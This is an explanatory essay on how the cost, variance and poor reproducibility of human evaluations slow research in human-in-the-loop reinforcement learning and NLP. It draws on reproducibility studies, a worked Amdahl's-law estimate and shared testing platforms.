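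## How much do cost, variance and poor reproducibility slow research?

Nobody has measured how much faster research would go if testing with people were cheap and easy to repeat. Evidence suggests that the cost leads researchers to skip human tests more than it delays their papers. Progress can therefore be fast on tasks that a program can score, but it is unclear how much of that progress reaches users.

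### How often researchers test with people

About half of the papers on preference-based reinforcement learning test their methods with people, according to a count in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025). Muslimani and Taylor searched Google for the field's usual terms and looked through papers that cite two influential works, including the one that introduced PEBBLE. They included conference, journal and workshop papers from 2012 to 2024, but not preprints, purely theoretical papers or papers on language models.

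Of the 45 entries, 22 had participants other than the authors. One paper is listed both as having such participants and as not having them, so the correct figure is 21 or 22 out of 44. Only nine of the studies with participants (41%) included non-experts, about one in five of the whole list. None described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail.

The studies were also small. Of the 22 entries, 18 give a number of participants, and half of those list 18 or fewer. The numbers are rough, though. The list gives 50 for the crowd experiment by Metcalf and colleagues because 50 people judged each pair of clips, but the experiment had 2,033 participants in total.

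Several researchers give cost as the reason for skipping human tests, though the count itself doesn't show why they are skipped. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the use of simulated feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies. Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers in B-Pref because a benchmark has to evaluate new methods quickly. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, also point out that few machine-learning researchers have run many studies with people, so most need time to learn how.

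The number of answers a task needs also affects whether people get to teach it. Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with simulated teachers on walking robots and on robot arms that used hammers and opened doors. For their 16 human participants, they chose two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, because these needed only 40 and 48 answers. Each session still took 1 to 1.5 hours. Each clip lasted two seconds, so 48 pairs for each of two methods add up to about six minutes of video. Instructions, practice and decisions took some of the remaining time, and participants probably spent much of it waiting for the agents to train between rounds of questions.

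### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

A published result saves other researchers time only if they can rely on it. The best evidence on this comes from natural language processing, where people often judge the text that programs produce. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, set out to repeat a balanced selection of these evaluations. They started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and lost most of them along the way:

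| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The search found the paper | 177 |
| It reported a suitable human evaluation that was cheap enough to repeat | 116 |
| An author replied to emails | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| At least one experiment had no important details missing | 15 |

Belz and colleagues found that the number of participants was unclear in 59 of the 116 suitable papers. Authors who couldn't help had often left the university where they did the work, and nobody had kept the files. Belz's team finally chose six experiments and found flaws in five.

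*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that other researchers could repeat only 5% of these evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. The figure was also 5% in a random sample of 20 other papers, but 5% of 20 is one paper, so the true share could easily be two or three times as high.

#### How the results compared

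Belz and colleagues call an evaluation reproducible if new people give similar judgments. (Many fields call this replicability, and use "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the same data and code.) They measure the gap between studies with a version of the coefficient of variation. For two studies, it is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average, after shifting the scale to start at 0. In one case, people rated the readability of a system's questions at 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, and new raters gave the same questions 3.85. On the shifted scale, these scores are 3.71 and 2.85, so the gap is 0.86 divided by the average of 3.28, or 26%.

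Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new attempts to repeat six experiments. The table shows the average gap and whether the systems kept their order:

| What people judged | People in each repeat | Average gap in scores | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 1% | 6 of 6 |
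| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 and 120 | 5% and 5% | 6 of 6, both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten text kept its meaning | 6 | 30% | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 and 4 | 43% and 23% | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 59% | 1 of 3 |

For a researcher choosing which method to build on, the order of the scores matters most. In the readability study, all the scores fell in the repeat but their order stayed the same, so the main conclusion held. In the study of rewritten text, one system scored highest in the original, with 90 out of 100, and lowest in the repeat, with 46.

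Five of the eight repeats kept the full order, but none of the five earlier repeats that Belz and colleagues compared in 2023 did. The newer repeats had an easier test because each covered only one quality, such as readability, whereas the earlier ones often covered several. All of these experiments had authors who were willing to help, so they are probably better documented than most.

Studies with more evaluators and simpler questions tended to have more reproducible results. In the rounds from 2023 to 2025, variation was below 23% in 13 of the 14 cases with at least seven evaluators. In the exception, evaluators had to count contradicted facts. The number of evaluators and the simplicity of the questions weren't assigned at random, so the pattern doesn't show how much adding evaluators alone would help.

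### How far this applies to interactive systems

These figures describe people who judge finished text, and no similar count seems to exist for reinforcement learning systems that interact with users. Repeating an interactive study is probably harder. Researchers can show the same summary to new people, but to repeat a study of an agent they need its trained policy, the environment, the interface and the response times. If the agent was a commercial assistant, the version studied may no longer be available. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) notes that frequent updates can make such studies impossible to replicate.

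If a system learns during a study, repeating the study with the same methods may still produce a different policy. Replicable bandit algorithms reduce this problem in large trials.

Belz and colleagues also left out evaluations that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments, follow people over time or need specialists such as doctors. These criteria would exclude many interactive studies. The CollabLLM trial, which paid 201 people $10 each, would just exceed the payment limit, and any health app trial lasting weeks would be too long.

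The 5% figure shouldn't be applied directly to user studies of games or robots, because interactive studies have some advantages. A game records every move and computes the score, so two laboratories can't disagree about how many soups a team delivered. A within-participant design also cancels out many differences between people. But the reasons behind the 5% figure, such as lost files and unreported procedures, could affect any field in which students run the studies and then leave.

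### How long one round of evidence takes

Waiting matters most when each result determines the next experiment. The time varies enormously:

| Setting | Example | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 60 training runs with small networks | 6.5 hours on a laptop |
| Online study | 73 people, each playing six games of Overcooked | 34 minutes per person, with many playing at once |
| Study in person | 19 sessions in which people taught simple tasks | 19 to 29 hours of sessions |
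| Clinical trial | The main trial of Oralytics | About 10 months |
| Product with many users | Cursor's training cycle for Composer | About 5 hours |

Preparing an online study probably takes longer than running the sessions. Researchers have to get ethics approval, build an interface, run a pilot and write clear instructions. A contest takes longer still, and BASALT's organisers recommend allowing at least three months for the final evaluation alone.

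Simulators can also generate experience far faster than any study with people can. Taylor and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, a program that learned a team video game from 180 years of simulated play per day, about 65,700 times normal speed.

A product with many users can produce evidence almost as quickly as a simulator, but only about reactions that appear quickly. A dental trial has to follow people for weeks to find out whether a habit lasts, and recruiting more participants doesn't shorten that period.

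#### The cost of small improvements

Variation between people slows research most when improvements are small. In the earlier within-participant example, detecting a 10-point difference took 79 people. If a team makes ten changes that each add 1 point, testing them separately would take about 7,840 people per change, or 78,400 in total. If the effects add up, 79 people are enough to test all ten changes together.

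A team with a limited budget will test all its changes together. If the result is positive, the team won't know which changes helped, and some may have made the system worse. A simulator can isolate the effect of each change at low cost, but only if the changes have the same effects with real people.

### If everything else gets faster

AI can speed up programming, simulation and analysis, but people still take the same time to play a game or form a habit. Let *h* be the share of a project's time spent on human testing, and suppose everything else becomes *k* times faster. If the stages happen one after another, the whole project becomes

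1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Suppose human testing takes 10 weeks of a 50-week project, or 20%. If everything else becomes ten times faster, the other 40 weeks shrink to 4 and the project takes 14 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the testing would still take 10 weeks, so the project could be at most 5 times faster.

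| Share of time spent on human testing | Speed-up if everything else is 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |

In the 50-week example, human testing takes 10 weeks, which is 20% of the original project but 71% of the faster, 14-week one. Speeding up testing is therefore much more valuable in the faster project. Cutting it to 5 weeks would shorten the original project by 10% and the faster one by about 36%.

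The percentages are invented, and the formula assumes a fixed amount of human testing. Testing will take up even more of the time if faster programming produces ten times as many methods and each needs its own user study, but less if simulators reliably eliminate the bad methods first. A team can also avoid the limit by not testing with people, as happened in about half of the papers on Muslimani and Taylor's list.

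### The case that the slowdown is modest

Researchers can often reuse a small amount of human judgment many times. Kharyal and colleagues used 1,300 human ratings to train 130 reward functions, and trained a separate agent with each function. Language-model developers also reuse human judgments through reward models, on a larger scale.

Better methods can also reduce the amount of feedback needed. Muslimani and Taylor's SDP method starts with recordings of bad behaviour, which are easy to produce, and labels them with the lowest possible reward. The reward model therefore learns to recognise bad behaviour before a person answers any questions. In their human study, SDP outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks. On the pole-balancing task, it did about equally well with human and simulated teachers. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier case in which three minutes of human demonstrations saved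 an agent seven hours of learning in simulated soccer.

Other sources of feedback need even less human time. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in place of a person. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer directly. AI has advanced quickly in both areas, so a shortage of user studies doesn't hold back every kind of progress.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, so it is unclear how much developers of assistants still depend on people. It also notes that early versions of Claude and Llama 2 went through several stages of training with human feedback. Developers may therefore need new human judgments as a model changes.

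### The case that the slowdown is large

Fast progress on tasks that a program can score may hide slow progress on other tasks. If a simulated test takes an afternoon and a user study takes two months, researchers have good reason to choose questions they can answer in simulation. They may then publish just as many papers while learning less about users.

For example, the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with role-played users improved greatly in simulation but showed no clear improvement with people. A team relying on the simulator could have spent months refining a method with little benefit for users.

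Taylor and colleagues warn that a method tuned for partly trained agents standing in for human teachers may need changes before it works well with people, and vice versa. Simulated tests can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong design, as well as to overestimate how good it is. Kharyal and colleagues found signs of such differences between human and simulated raters. People used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which the simulated raters wouldn't do.

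In software development, too, speeding up one stage need not speed up the final result by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, speedups of 2.8 times in coding (the highest figure) and 1.3 times in releases would mean that AI did not speed up about 64% of the work behind a release.

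That calculation is only a rough guide, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. The study also doesn't show that testing with people caused the gap, which could come from code review, planning or a lack of demand. Releases and downloads are closer to users than lines of code are, but neither shows whether a program helps the people who install it.

The two cases mostly concern different goals. A shortage of human participants hardly matters for a system that has to prove a theorem. But the goal of a health app or a household robot is its effect on people, so skipping the human test leaves the main question unanswered. General assistants fall in between, since a program can check their code but not whether their advice improves someone's life.

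### Ways to speed up human testing

#### Shared platforms

A shared platform spares each team from building its own website, server and data storage. Taylor and colleagues released one called HIPPO Gym in 2021. Participants can use it in a web browser to demonstrate a task, give feedback or point out mistakes, and researchers can connect it to standard simulated environments. It was designed to handle hundreds or thousands of users. Muslimani and Taylor nevertheless ran their later study in person, and a researcher went through the instructions with each participant.

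*Pairit* (2026) presents a newer platform for live experiments in which people work with each other or with AI. A researcher describes the experiment in a configuration file, and the software checks the file for errors before the study starts. In one study on the platform, 2,234 people each worked with a partner, either another person or an AI, to create advertisements. In another, 2,500 people negotiated with each other while an AI gave some of them advice. These studies are good evidence that the software works at that scale, but they provide little evidence of how many other teams will adopt it, because the platform's developers took part in them.

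*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) proposes turning published studies into programs that others can rerun with simulated participants. Such a program would preserve the procedure, which papers often omit, and could reveal a broken questionnaire before researchers pay people to fill it in. Researchers would still need to check the simulated answers against human ones.

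#### Released data

Researchers can use released recordings to do new work without new participants, as they continue to do with the 2019 Overcooked games. Kharyal and colleagues have released their human ratings, and Muslimani and Taylor planned to release an anonymised version of their data.

Reuse has a cost, though. If hundreds of papers depend on the same few players, they will share whatever is unusual about those players.

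#### Registration and checklists

Advance registration means publishing the hypothesis, sample size and exclusion rules before collecting data. This adds some work at the start, but makes it harder to present a chance result as a finding, which other teams then spend months trying to build on. Researchers normally register clinical trials this way, and the Hanabi challenge requires them to register before an official test. Nobody seems to have counted how many user studies of learning agents are registered.

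Conferences have introduced checklists that ask authors to report how they ran their experiments, but Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that authors still don't release enough information for others to repeat their work. They recommend publishing the files that participants saw, along with a detailed record of the procedure, and testing whether a new evaluation method gives repeatable results before using it in a full study.

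#### Paying for repeats

Repeating someone else's study takes as long as running a new one and usually brings less credit. ReproNLP tried to change this in 2025 by offering researchers a choice of 21 papers and the materials needed to repeat them. All eight submissions came from labs that were already partners in the project behind it. A separate track, open to repeats of any earlier work, received no submissions. The project's main grant had ended in May 2024, and the organisers expect the 2025 round to be the last.
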